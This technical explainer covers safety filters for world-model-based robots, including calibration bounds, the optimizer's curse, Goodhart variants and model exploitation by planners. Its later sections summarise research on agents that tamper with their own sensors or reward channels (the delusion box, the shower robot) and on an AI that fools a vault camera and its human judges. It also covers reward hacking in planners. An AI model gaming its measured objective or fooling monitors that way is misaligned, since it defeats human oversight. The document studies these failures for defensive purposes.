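Gibbs and Candès proved that over T steps, without a cap, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ) / (Tλ)

With Cao and Bansal's settings, this bound is 17/T, or 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000. The proof needs no assumption about the data. When αₜ falls below zero, the radius is infinite, so no error can exceed it and αₜ rises. When αₜ goes above 1, every step counts as a miss and αₜ falls. Because αₜ therefore stays in or near the range from 0 to 1, the decreases from misses and the increases from other steps must nearly cancel, which happens only if the share of misses is close to α.

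This result is weaker than it may appear. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, point out that a rule can achieve the right long-run share of misses without using any information about the data. For example, repeatedly using an infinite radius for four steps and an empty prediction set on the fifth would give exactly 20% misses. The misses can also cluster. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) notes that long-run calibration does not guarantee the intended coverage within any short window. A robot is most likely to need a valid radius during a short window, such as the second before a collision.

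Cao and Bansal's theorem adds the effect of the cap. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of time steps at which the prediction error exceeds the radius is at most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ)

where α_traj is the share of steps in which a calibration run may exceed the cap, and α_cal is the share of runs that may break even that limit. An error exceeds the capped radius only if it exceeds the adaptive radius or the cap, so the proof adds the two shares. In their hardware experiments, both α_traj and α_cal were 0.25. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, the theorem therefore allows the error to exceed the radius in up to 56% of steps, and it holds with a probability of at least 75%.

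The part of the theorem about the cap assumes the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. A slippery zone that was absent from calibration breaks that assumption, so the theorem does not cover the situation the filter is meant to handle.

The robot may not be safe even when the error is within the radius, because the search allows for an error in the next latent state but V assumes that the world model is right from then on. Cao and Bansal say that their method is reactive and "does not provide formal safety guarantees".

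### A vase and a tomato

The evidence for the filter is therefore experimental. In simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the world model had only its natural errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the other methods. Cao and Bansal then created larger errors by changing the time each model step represented from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2 seconds, or by giving the model images that were two or four steps old.

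Under these changes, Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the filter with no adaptation. UNISafe had the fewest failures but left many tasks unfinished, because its disagreement score kept crossing the threshold and the safety policy kept taking over, which stalled the arm. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished than before, partly because the ordinary controller had no training in resuming after an intervention. They argue that an unfinished task is less serious than a broken vase, and by that standard UNISafe seems to have done better under these changes than its success rate suggests.

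A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded actions under three conditions: normal operation, a sudden jerk that threw the tomato out of the dustpan, and images delayed by ten steps (two-thirds of a second). For each condition, they used 20 recordings that had ended in failure and 20 in success. They ran each of these with four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

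In normal operation, every filter rescued many of the failed throws. With the sudden jerk, ACoFi and the filter with no adaptation rescued few, while Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe rescued many. With old images, the next-best filter rescued half as many as Cao and Bansal's. Because the actions came from recordings, these runs could not reproduce the stalling that UNISafe showed in simulation.

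The filter that searches for the worst case took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but this was still within the arm's 67-millisecond control cycle.

### Why uncertainty can fall while error grows

With the slippery car, the problem was low disagreement about a single step. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem, which occurs when a latent model predicts many steps ahead without new observations. The paper studies two versions of the recurrent state space model, the type of world model Cao and Bansal used for the car.

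One experiment compared predicted and actual body positions for four simulated robots. The 50-step predictions started from the states where an ensemble's members disagreed least (familiar states) and most (unfamiliar states), and the same actions were then run in the simulator. The position error grew from both kinds of starting state. Disagreement stayed low from familiar states, and from unfamiliar ones it began high but quickly fell to the same level.

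Berger and colleagues' explanation is that the latent model pulls its predictions towards regions that were common in training, whether or not the real robot would go there. The ensemble has plenty of data about those regions, so its members make similar predictions. A model that predicted physical quantities directly instead became unstable from an unfamiliar start, and its uncertainty stayed high. The evidence for the pull comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, and the researchers describe the pull as an observation, not a definitive finding.

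Seo and colleagues found a related effect when their world model simulated a car driving into a region missing from the training data: the simulated car jumped to a safe place. UNISafe therefore scores the transition, which is the latent state and action together. In one test, a detector that looked only at the predicted latent state correctly classified 56% of unsafe states, compared with 95% for UNISafe.

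New observations help with this problem. When Berger and colleagues let the model correct its latent state at every step, the large initial errors from unfamiliar starting states shrank. But engineers train V on simulated futures, which contain no new observations to correct the state, so a disagreement score used in that training may miss errors that build up over many steps.

### A wider margin for unfamiliar readings

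Disagreement can also measure uncertainty about the current reading. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, use it to adjust the margin in Dean and colleagues' measurement-robust condition. For a single estimated quantity, their margin is

ε = φ × uncertainty score of the current reading

where φ is the largest ratio of actual error to uncertainty score in the calibration data. If that ratio is 0.5 m, a familiar reading with a score of 1 gets a margin of 0.5 m, and a strange one with a score of 8 gets 4 m.

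The experiments tested two ways of computing the score. One measures disagreement among several perception networks. The other, SCOD, uses a single network and compares its response to the new input with a stored summary of the training data. A small simulated racing car had learned to estimate the distance and direction of round obstacles from laser scans. In testing, it faced much larger squares, triangles and stars, with 1,000 runs per filter.

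| | Standard filter | Adaptive margin, SCOD | Adaptive margin, several networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
| Got stuck | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Collided | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| True distance within the estimated error range | – | 20.6% | 70.3% |

In a second simulation, a four-legged robot with a camera faced a cube in fog-like conditions after training on spheres in clear conditions. The robot collided in 97 of 100 runs with the standard filter and in none with either adaptive filter.

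The last row of the table shows that the error bound behind these results was not valid. With SCOD, the true distance was outside the range about four times in five, so the measurement-robust theorem did not apply. The margin was large enough to prevent collisions in these tests, but there is no proof that it would be elsewhere. The margin was also sensitive to how Yun and Azizan filtered the calibration data. Restoring a few outliers more than doubled φ for distance and raised the share of SCOD runs that got stuck from 3.9% to 71.7%.

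According to the paper, its safety assurances depend on the uncertainty score detecting unfamiliar readings. If a radar overestimated distances by 4 m but its signals otherwise looked normal, the score would be low and the safety margin small.

### What a check assumes about the sensors

Prediction error would not reveal that radar fault either. In the braking run from the first section, the estimated distance was always 4 m too long, but it fell by exactly the distance the car travelled, so every new reading matched the prediction. Comparing predictions with later readings can reveal a change in a sensor's error, but not a constant error present from the start.

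Cao and Bansal's check also depends on the encoder. The encoder receives the predicted latent state as well as the new observation, so if it gives the prediction too much weight, z will stay close to ẑ and the error will look small. When z and ẑ do differ, the check does not show whether the world model or the observation is at fault. In the tests with old images, a timestamp would have shown directly that the observations were out of date. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes the freshness of observations among the checks that a system should make before it acts.

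A check on predictions can also detect an error too late. A car travelling over ice at a constant 20 m/s behaves as a model of a dry road predicts. The error appears only when the car brakes and slows at 2 m/s² instead of the predicted 8. If it first brakes 28 m from an obstacle, the check may detect the problem within a tenth of a second, but the car will still hit the obstacle at 17 m/s. The car would have to test its brakes earlier to detect the problem in time. Ma and colleagues suggest this kind of probing for a walking robot when the ground's friction is uncertain.

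### What independent sensors add

A second sensor can reveal a constant error that it does not share. If a laser scanner measures 24 m when the radar measures 28 m, at least one of them is wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes software that tests whether the outputs of a car's perception modules are consistent, for example the obstacles found by camera and by laser. One version looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain the test results. In a driving simulator, some versions detected faults early enough to stop the car before an accident, and the checks typically took less than five milliseconds.

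Detecting a fault is different from identifying which part is faulty. The braking car only needs to detect a fault, because it can use the shorter of the two distances and will be safe if either sensor is right. Two conflicting estimates of tyre grip are harder, because neither the lower nor the higher one is always the safe choice. A third estimate could show which one is wrong, but only if at least one of the first two is right. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) gives an example in which the software can identify the faulty module only when there is a single fault.

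Adding sensors helps less when one cause can affect several of them. Heavy rain may degrade a camera and a laser scanner together, just as excess lift helped cause both of the A320's ground tests to fail at Warsaw.

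## How choosing among actions favours errors in the estimate

A system can rely on a bad estimate even when no sensor is faulty. Suppose a car's radar measures the free road in three lanes, each of which really has 30 m. The readings are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 2 m. If the car takes the lane with the longest reading, that reading will average 31.7 m. The radar is equally accurate in all three lanes, but the car chose this one because its reading was high, and the highest of three readings usually has a positive error.

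Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where organisations rank options by their estimated value. With three equally good options, the estimate for the chosen one is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and this rises to about 2.0 with 30 options.

The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. If they are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. (The 0.54 comes from Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction*; the original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error.) The option with the highest estimate is still the best one to choose in these examples, but its estimate is too optimistic.

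### How much to discount a high estimate

Let h be the true safety margin that an action would leave, and let ĥ = h + e be a safety filter's estimate of it. Suppose the true margins of the candidate actions are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ_h², and the error e is independent and normal with mean zero and variance σ_e².

The variance of ĥ is then σ_h² + σ_e². Its covariance with h is σ_h², because the error is unrelated to h. When two quantities are jointly normal, the expected value of one given the other lies on a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance. Therefore

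expected h given ĥ = μ + [σ_h² / (σ_h² + σ_e²)] × (ĥ − μ)

The fraction is below 1 whenever there is any error, so the expected true margin is closer to the mean than the estimate is. If μ is zero and both standard deviations are 1 m, an action with an estimated margin of 2 m has an expected true margin of 1 m. The probability that its true margin is negative is 7.9%. An engineer who only calculated how often the error exceeds 2 m would get 2.3%.

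Smith and Winkler propose applying a Bayesian discount of this kind to every estimate before comparing options. If the assumed distributions are right, the chosen option is then, on average, as good as its discounted estimate, however many options were compared. A filter needs more than accuracy on average, because an action with an expected margin of 1 m can still be unsafe.

The discount also depends on which actions the planner considers. If a more aggressive planner proposes actions whose true margins average −2 m, the expected true margin given the same 2 m estimate is zero. A discount calculated for the old planner is now much too small, even though the sensor and its noise are unchanged.

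### Fifty attractive actions

Suppose a planner finds an action that would save time but has a true margin of −0.5 m. The estimate's error has a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the filter admits any action with an estimated margin of zero or more. It therefore admits this action if the error is at least 0.5 m, which has a probability of about 4.8%. Engineers who test the filter on single actions of this kind will measure the same error rate.

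Now suppose there are 50 such actions with independent errors, and the planner prefers all of them to any safe alternative. The probability that the filter wrongly admits at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.048)⁵⁰ ≈ 91%

The planner tests the actions it ranks highest and takes one that passes, using no information about the filter's errors. Any of the 50 actions that passes must have an error of at least 0.5 m, even though the errors average zero.

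The independence assumption matters a great deal. If all the estimates come from the same radar reading and the same model, all 50 actions will share much of the error. The next table shows how the probability of at least one wrong admission varies with the correlation between the errors of any two actions.

| Unsafe actions tried | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 | Identical errors |
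|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 39% | 24% | 11% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 91% | 46% | 16% | 4.8% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 64% | 20% | 4.8% |

If the error is the same for all 50 actions, searching among them adds no risk, but when the filter is wrong it admits all 50. Repeatedly proposing a single action can also add risk. If the sensor noise is independent in every control cycle, a planner that proposes the same unsafe action ten times a second has 50 chances in five seconds to get it admitted.

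Some filters search over actions themselves. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes one that, in a block-stacking task, samples 100 actions from a learned policy and 100 noisy copies of the proposed action. It then keeps the actions whose estimated safety exceeds a threshold and picks the one nearest to the proposed action. The noisy copies resemble one another, so the errors in their safety estimates are probably strongly correlated.

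The filter in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) chooses the highest-value action among those with a predicted risk below a limit. If there are none, it chooses the action with the lowest predicted risk. This fallback is subject to the optimizer's curse in its original form because it ranks actions by the estimate itself.

A planner that ranks admitted actions by speed or progress can select for error in a second way, if progress is correlated with the error. If both are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.1, the fastest of 50 actions has an average error of only 0.07 m before any filtering. *The random analyst* (2026), which studies searches among statistical estimators, proves that a large enough search can amplify even a vanishing correlation. The search has to be enormous if the candidates are independent, and in this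 example it would take more than 10⁶⁰ candidates to reach an average error of 0.5 m.

The same effect can occur when software tests modified versions of itself. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a system whose proposed changes all make it slightly worse. The system adopts the best-scoring version whenever that version appears to beat the current one on a fresh test. The probability of adopting a worse version rises with the number of versions tried and falls with the size of the test. Real performance declines with each adoption, even though each one looks like an improvement.

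In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a simulated robot arm. A neural network proposed up to 75 short action sequences at a time, and a second simulator with deliberate errors predicted their results. One selection rule discarded every candidate with a predicted safety violation and chose the remaining candidate with the best task score. With noise in the predicted object positions, this rule chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions when given five candidates and in 161 when given 75.

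This rise is much slower than the one in the independent column of the table, perhaps because a safe candidate often had the best score. The count also leaves out decisions where no candidate passed, which presumably happened more often with five candidates. So part of the rise may come from situations where only a long search found an action that seemed safe.

More candidates still helped on average. Khattar and colleagues compared searches with one candidate and with 75 across 60 tasks, using a rule that weighed safety against progress. With the faulty simulators, the share of runs with a violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator it fell to 4.5%, so the simulator errors removed most of the search's safety benefit.

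### Bounds that survive a search

If the estimated margin is within ε of the true margin for every state and action, a fixed buffer of ε covers the error, no matter how many actions the planner searches or how it chooses among them.

A bound on the average error gives no such protection. In the 50-action example, the average size of an error is 0.24 m, but every wrongly admitted action has an error of at least 0.5 m. A conformal threshold that covers 95% of errors on typical actions has the same weakness, because a search can favour actions whose errors exceed the threshold.

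*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) works out how much damage errors of a fixed size η can do to a filter for generated text. In its worst case, every unsafe option looks better than it is by η and every safe option looks worse by η. If the filter accepts options with an estimated value of at least c, their average true value is at least

c + η(1 − 2M)

where M is the share of accepted options whose true value is below c. Even if all of them are below it, the average is at most η too low. Raising the threshold by η makes up for this.

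When no uniform bound is available, engineers can limit the planner to N tries and divide the acceptable risk δ equally among them, as they can among the time steps of a run. The filter must then wrongly admit each action with a probability of at most δ/N. In the example with independent errors, an extra margin of 0.43 m brings the total risk over 50 tries back to the original 4.8%, and 1,000 tries require an extra 0.67 m.

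*A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to certify control plans. The software simulates a plan in many random scenarios, counts the violations and calculates an upper limit on the probability of a violation. If the limit is too high, the software produces a more cautious plan and tests again. Each test gives a bad plan another chance to pass by luck, so the method fixes the maximum number of tests in advance, divides the permitted probability of a false certificate among the tests and uses new scenarios each time. The certificate then holds whichever passing plan the software selects.

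Dividing the risk among several tests raises the limit on the probability of a violation only slightly. With no violations in 1,000 scenarios and 99.9% confidence, the limit is 0.69% for a single test, 0.92% if the software may run ten tests and 1.4% if it may run a thousand. However, the scenarios come from a probabilistic model, and the theorem assumes that the real system is a draw from that model. Dividing the risk protects against false certificates caused by lucky samples, but not against those caused by mistakes in the model. The method is also unsuitable for a planner that searches a continuous range of actions, unless engineers can limit how much the error varies between neighbouring actions.

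### When very large errors are not rare

These extra margins grow slowly with the number of tries because very large normal errors are extremely rare. The margins grow faster if the errors are heavy-tailed, which means that most may be small but the probability of a large one falls slowly with its size. A radar could have roughly this kind of error if it usually has little noise but occasionally detects a more distant object instead of the nearest one. If errors with the same standard deviation of 0.3 m follow a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the extra margin is 1.3 m for 50 tries and 4.4 m for 1,000.

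A high estimate is also weaker evidence of safety when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose half the candidate actions have a true margin of +0.5 m and half have −0.5 m. The table gives the probability that an action is unsafe given the filter's estimate of its margin.

| Estimated margin | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors | Normal errors, twice as large for unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.4% | 0.7% | 11% |
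| 1 m | 0.002% | 2.1% | 8% |
| 2 m | under 0.0001% | 12% | 96% |
| 5 m | under 0.0001% | 31% | nearly 100% |

In the middle column, the risk rises with the estimate and approaches 50%, the share of unsafe actions among all candidates. An estimate of 5 m requires a huge error whether the action is safe or not. When errors have heavy tails, an error of 5.5 m is not much rarer than one of 4.5 m, so the estimate is only weak evidence of whether the action is safe.

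In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this. They consider a proxy equal to the true value plus an independent error, and accept only options whose proxy exceeds a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value of the accepted options approaches the average of all options as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit. They note that the threshold could represent an agent that picks a random acceptable action, which is close to how a filter with an indifferent planner works.

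El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish cases where further selection is useless from cases where it is harmful. Their analysis suggests that when errors follow a power law, a high correlation between proxy and goal gives little protection. Even with a correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% of options may be counterproductive.

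*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the size of the errors depends on the true value and the largest errors occur among bad options, choosing the highest score can be worse than choosing at random, even if the errors are normally distributed. The last column of the table illustrates this result. In one simulation where choosing the highest score failed, the score still ranked pairs of options correctly 83% of the time. This would matter for a vehicle if its estimates were least accurate near the edge of the safe set, as they might be during emergency braking.

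There is some evidence that heavy tails are uncommon in the scores that learned models give to language-model answers. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source models of this kind, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. Gui and colleagues found few failures of this type on real sets of answers, and all of those failures were in code generation. Neither result is about estimates of a physical state. Ordinary testing is also poor at detecting the problem. A defect that affects one action in a million will probably not appear in a test of a thousand actions, but a planner that searches millions of actions is likely to encounter it.

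### Goodhart's law in a safety filter

Researchers often call these effects Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen, using a model with the same form as a safety filter. In the model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can measure only a proxy M, and permits the states where M is at least some threshold c. For a filter, G is the true h, M is the estimated h and c is the required margin.

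The effect in the 50-action example is called regressional Goodhart. Selecting for a high proxy value also selects for a high error whenever the proxy is inexact. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest variant of Goodhart's law to overcome, because the Bayesian discount corrects for it.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection leads to conditions where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose engineers measure the braking car's stopping distance at 15 and 20 m/s and draw a straight line through the two results, 14.1 m and 25 m. Between those speeds the line overestimates the distance by at most 0.4 m, which is safe. At 30 m/s the line gives 46.9 m, but the car needs 56.3 m. A planner that looks for fast routes will tend to choose speeds at which the line's estimate is dangerously short. A discount based on errors between 15 and 20 m/s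 will not correct this.

The straight line is an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. They distinguish it from a change in regime, where the relationship itself changes. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. For the car, driving from a dry road onto ice is a change in regime.

In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action changes the relationship between proxy and goal. A model of wind speeds may be accurate until someone uses it to decide where to build many windmills, which slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even when the original relationship is known with certainty. Something similar happens in a filter when an action affects the sensor reading. If the car turns so that an obstacle leaves the radar's field of view, the software may report a clear road although the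 obstacle is still there.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. The best-known version is named after a story about colonial India, where the authorities supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. With a safety filter, the other agent can be the component that proposes actions. If engineers train it to finish tasks and penalise it each time the filter intervenes, the penalty depends on ĥ, so training favours whatever raises ĥ, whether or not it also raises h.

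### Actions that change what the sensors report

An action that alters a sensor's output can create an error much larger than any found in normal operation. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analyse an extreme version that they call the delusion box, a hypothetical mechanism between the world and the agent's inputs. When the world produces an observation o, the agent receives d(o), and the agent chooses the function d as part of its action. Initially d leaves every observation unchanged.

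They compare four idealised agents with unlimited computing power. The first maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observations, so it can program the box to deliver a constant reward of 1. Let p be the probability that the agent assigns to the existence of such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Trying the box is worth at least p per step. Not trying it is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

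p > 1/(2 − r̄)

which is about 67% if r̄ is 0.5.

The second agent has a goal defined by its observations, and it uses the box to produce observations that meet that goal. The third tries to predict its observations and uses the box to make them predictable. The fourth tries to learn as much as possible about its environment. Ring and Orseau argue that it will not use the box consistently, because observations it programmed itself teach it little. They present these results as arguments, not formal proofs.

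The first three agents use the box because their objectives are functions of what they observe. A filter's condition ĥ ≥ 0 is also a function of observations, since the software computes ĥ from them. An action that changes the observations can meet the condition just as well as one that moves the car away from danger.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, add the same gap to a standard model of learning from rewards. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, related by a corruption function that can differ between states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The error is the same on every visit, so it doesn't average out as ordinary noise would, and a robot that seeks high observed reward has a reason to stay there.

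Everitt and colleagues prove that if rewards can be corrupted in any way whatsoever, no method of choosing actions is reliable. For every possible world there is a mirror world in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and a different corruption function produces the same observations. The robot cannot distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and its average true rewards per step in the two worlds add up to 1. If the robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, the reward for cakes may be the corrupted one. A guarantee therefore needs a domain assumption about how observed and true rewards are related.

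Everitt and colleagues assume that certain states are known to be free of corruption and that at most a fixed number of the others are corrupt. They considered assuming instead that observed and true rewards never differ by more than some ε, a uniform bound that would hold whatever a search selected, but rejected this because it fails in all their examples. In the shower example, the observed reward is the maximum, while the true reward may be zero.

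Under that kind of assumption, some randomness can help. Suppose 1,000 states have a high observed reward and ten of them are corrupt. If the corrupt ones have the highest readings, a robot that picks the maximum always ends up in one of them, but one that picks at random from the 1,000 does so 1% of the time. Everitt and colleagues analyse a rule of this type, called quantilisation, which works best when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

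On their robot arm, Khattar and colleagues tested a related rule that chooses at random but favours higher-scoring candidates. In the best case for one type of simulator error, this reduced the share of runs with a violation from 9.5% to 7.2%. The best degree of randomness depended on the type of error.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe a more capable system, an AI that controls a vault protecting a diamond. The AI searches through long sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted picture looks good to human judges. The picture will look good if the diamond is safe, but also if the sequence replaces the diamond with a fake or interferes with the camera. The search does not distinguish between these outcomes because it scores plans only by the predicted picture.

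Because the prediction is accurate in both cases, a monitor that compares predicted observations with real ones, like Cao and Bansal's, would find no error. More cameras would make it harder for a plan to produce a false picture, and Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors. But they do not want to depend on them, since they might fail against sufficiently complex plans. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

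To predict the picture from a camera that someone has interfered with, the prediction model must represent the interference in some form. Christiano and colleagues propose training a second component, a reporter, to use this information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Humans can provide correct answers for training only in situations that they understand. A reporter that accurately translates the model's information will give the correct answers in those situations, but so will a reporter that predicts what a human would conclude from the video. The second reporter will be wrong whenever the picture would fool a human. If the humans made no mistakes in the training data, both reporters fit it equally well.

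## Whether planning and training widen the gap between estimate and world

A car that takes the lane with the longest radar reading chooses once, whereas a planner chooses several times a second, often after simulating hundreds of possible futures. Training adjusts a controller over millions of steps. If planning or training takes place inside a world model, it can find behaviour that scores well in the model but badly in the world. Researchers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the term to Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) and Janner and colleagues (2019), though researchers had used "exploit" in this sense since at least 1996.

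A model error can cause harm without being exploited. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives two examples of systems acting on a wrong model: an agent that passes through the walls of a simulated maze because its model allows it, and a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on. Only the first clearly involves a search that found the error and used it.

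### Models that rank two policies the wrong way round

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value, written J, is the average total reward it earns, with later rewards counting for less. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation as a reversal in the ranking of two policies, π and π′:

J in the world: π is better than π′

J in the model: π′ is better than π

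Suppose a car earns points for arriving early and loses points for collisions. On a wet road, braking early is worth 8 points on average and braking late is worth 3. In a model that assumes a dry road, braking early is worth 8 and braking late is worth 9, so optimising in that model selects late braking, which is the worse policy on the wet road.

Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking in the same way in 2022. In their definition, the world stays fixed and two reward functions, one true and one a proxy, rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. The 2026 paper proves that every case of model exploitation corresponds to a case of reward hacking, but the converse is false. For example, if one function rewards turning left and the other rewards turning right, they rank "always left" and "always right" in opposite orders. No error in a world model could cause that reversal, because neither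 reward depends on where the turns lead.

The main theorem applies when the set of policies contains some policy and every policy with nearly the same action probabilities. A wrong model can then be exploited unless every pair of policies has exactly the same ranking in the model as in the world, or all policies have the same value in the model or in the world.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the policy's value in the model and lowers it in the world, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no policy has such a change, the two values always increase in the same direction, and the paper shows that the two rankings must then agree completely. The theorem also holds for the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the best one, so considering only good policies does not avoid the problem.

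Limiting the policies to a finite list helps more with proxy rewards than with models. Skalse and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, any finite list has a proxy reward that ranks the policies differently from the true reward but never reverses the order of any two, for example because it treats some as equal. The 2026 paper gives a counterexample to the same claim about models.

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but the difference in value may be tiny, and an optimiser may never come across the pair. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, and a controller that knows the true state.

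It also concerns rewards, whereas a safety filter checks whether a number is above a threshold. A radar that overestimates every distance by 4 m still ranks any two distances correctly, yet it lets the filter approve unsafe states. Conversely, a model might misrank two routes that both stay far from any obstacle, which would waste time but not reduce safety.

### How far ahead a model can be trusted

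To separate small reversals from large ones, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a tolerance ε. A reversal counts only if the model and the world each favour their preferred policy by more than ε. Let δ be the model's largest one-step error, measured as total variation distance, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. No reversal larger than ε is possible if the effective planning horizon is at most

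H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, H is about 10.6 steps, or roughly one second for a robot that makes ten decisions a second.

The formula can also be solved for ε, which gives the largest reversal that could occur at a given horizon. For a model with δ = 0.001:

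| Effective horizon (steps) | Largest possible reversal | As a share of the maximum total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9.0 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

For short horizons, the possible reversal grows roughly with the square of the horizon, because each step adds a chance of up to δ that the model's future departs from the real one, and each departure can affect all later rewards. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a similar quadratic bound for models that predict latent states. Errors in predicting the reward itself grow only linearly with the horizon.

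The bound is tight, so some pairs of models reach it, but most will have smaller reversals. Total variation also penalizes small position errors too heavily for a robot. Suppose a model divides the road into 1 mm cells and always puts the car one cell too far forward. The predicted cell is never the true one, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon is only 1.1 steps, although an error of 1 mm would rarely matter.

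### Planners that search for too long

Some experiments find that planners reach places where the model is wrong. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Its planner starts with random action sequences and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the predicted distance to a goal, measured in the model's latent space. At 720 points, they ran the planned actions in the simulator to find the true distance.

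The first ten adjustments reduced the true distance from 25.3 to 23.0. It was 22.8 after 30 adjustments and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, so the gap between the predicted and true distances nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

They also tested whether the model could still tell good plans from bad ones. At each of 300 states, they took eight plans from each of three sources and compared the model's ranking with the plans' results in the simulator.

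| Source of the eight plans | Correlation between predicted and true ranking | How often the model picked the best plan | Average overestimate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 adjustments | −0.03 | 12.0% | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27.0% | 1.9 |
| Generator trained on recorded actions | 0.28 | 22.0% | 1.2 |

Random guessing would pick the best plan 12.5% of the time. The model could rank ordinary plans moderately well, but not the plans that the search had produced by optimising the model's predictions. A test on recorded actions would therefore have overstated how well the model would work inside this planner.

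Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the same effect with a learned score in place of a learned world model. They trained small neural networks on comparisons between pairs of recordings to score a robot's behaviour. At each step, the planner generated 256 variations on the actions of an imitation policy, simulated them for 20 steps and averaged them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. A harder search put more of the weight on the top-scoring variations. The simulation was exact, so the score was the planner's only source of error.

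| Task and source of comparisons | Imitation policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search using the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Open a drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Slide a plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |
| Run (two-legged "cheetah"), 2,000 crowd-sourced | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hop, 2,000 crowd-sourced | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |

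When the score was trained on human comparisons, hard search opened the drawer in none of 20 runs, while the imitation policy opened it every time. Yet this score had the best test results of any that Bakshi and Bose trained, agreeing with 97% of held-out human judgements. The problem seems to lie in 55 of the 300 pairs, where the person could not tell the two items apart. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, but never when they used only the other 245, also in true order. The planner has to choose between similar plans, and the 55 close pairs carried the information it needed.

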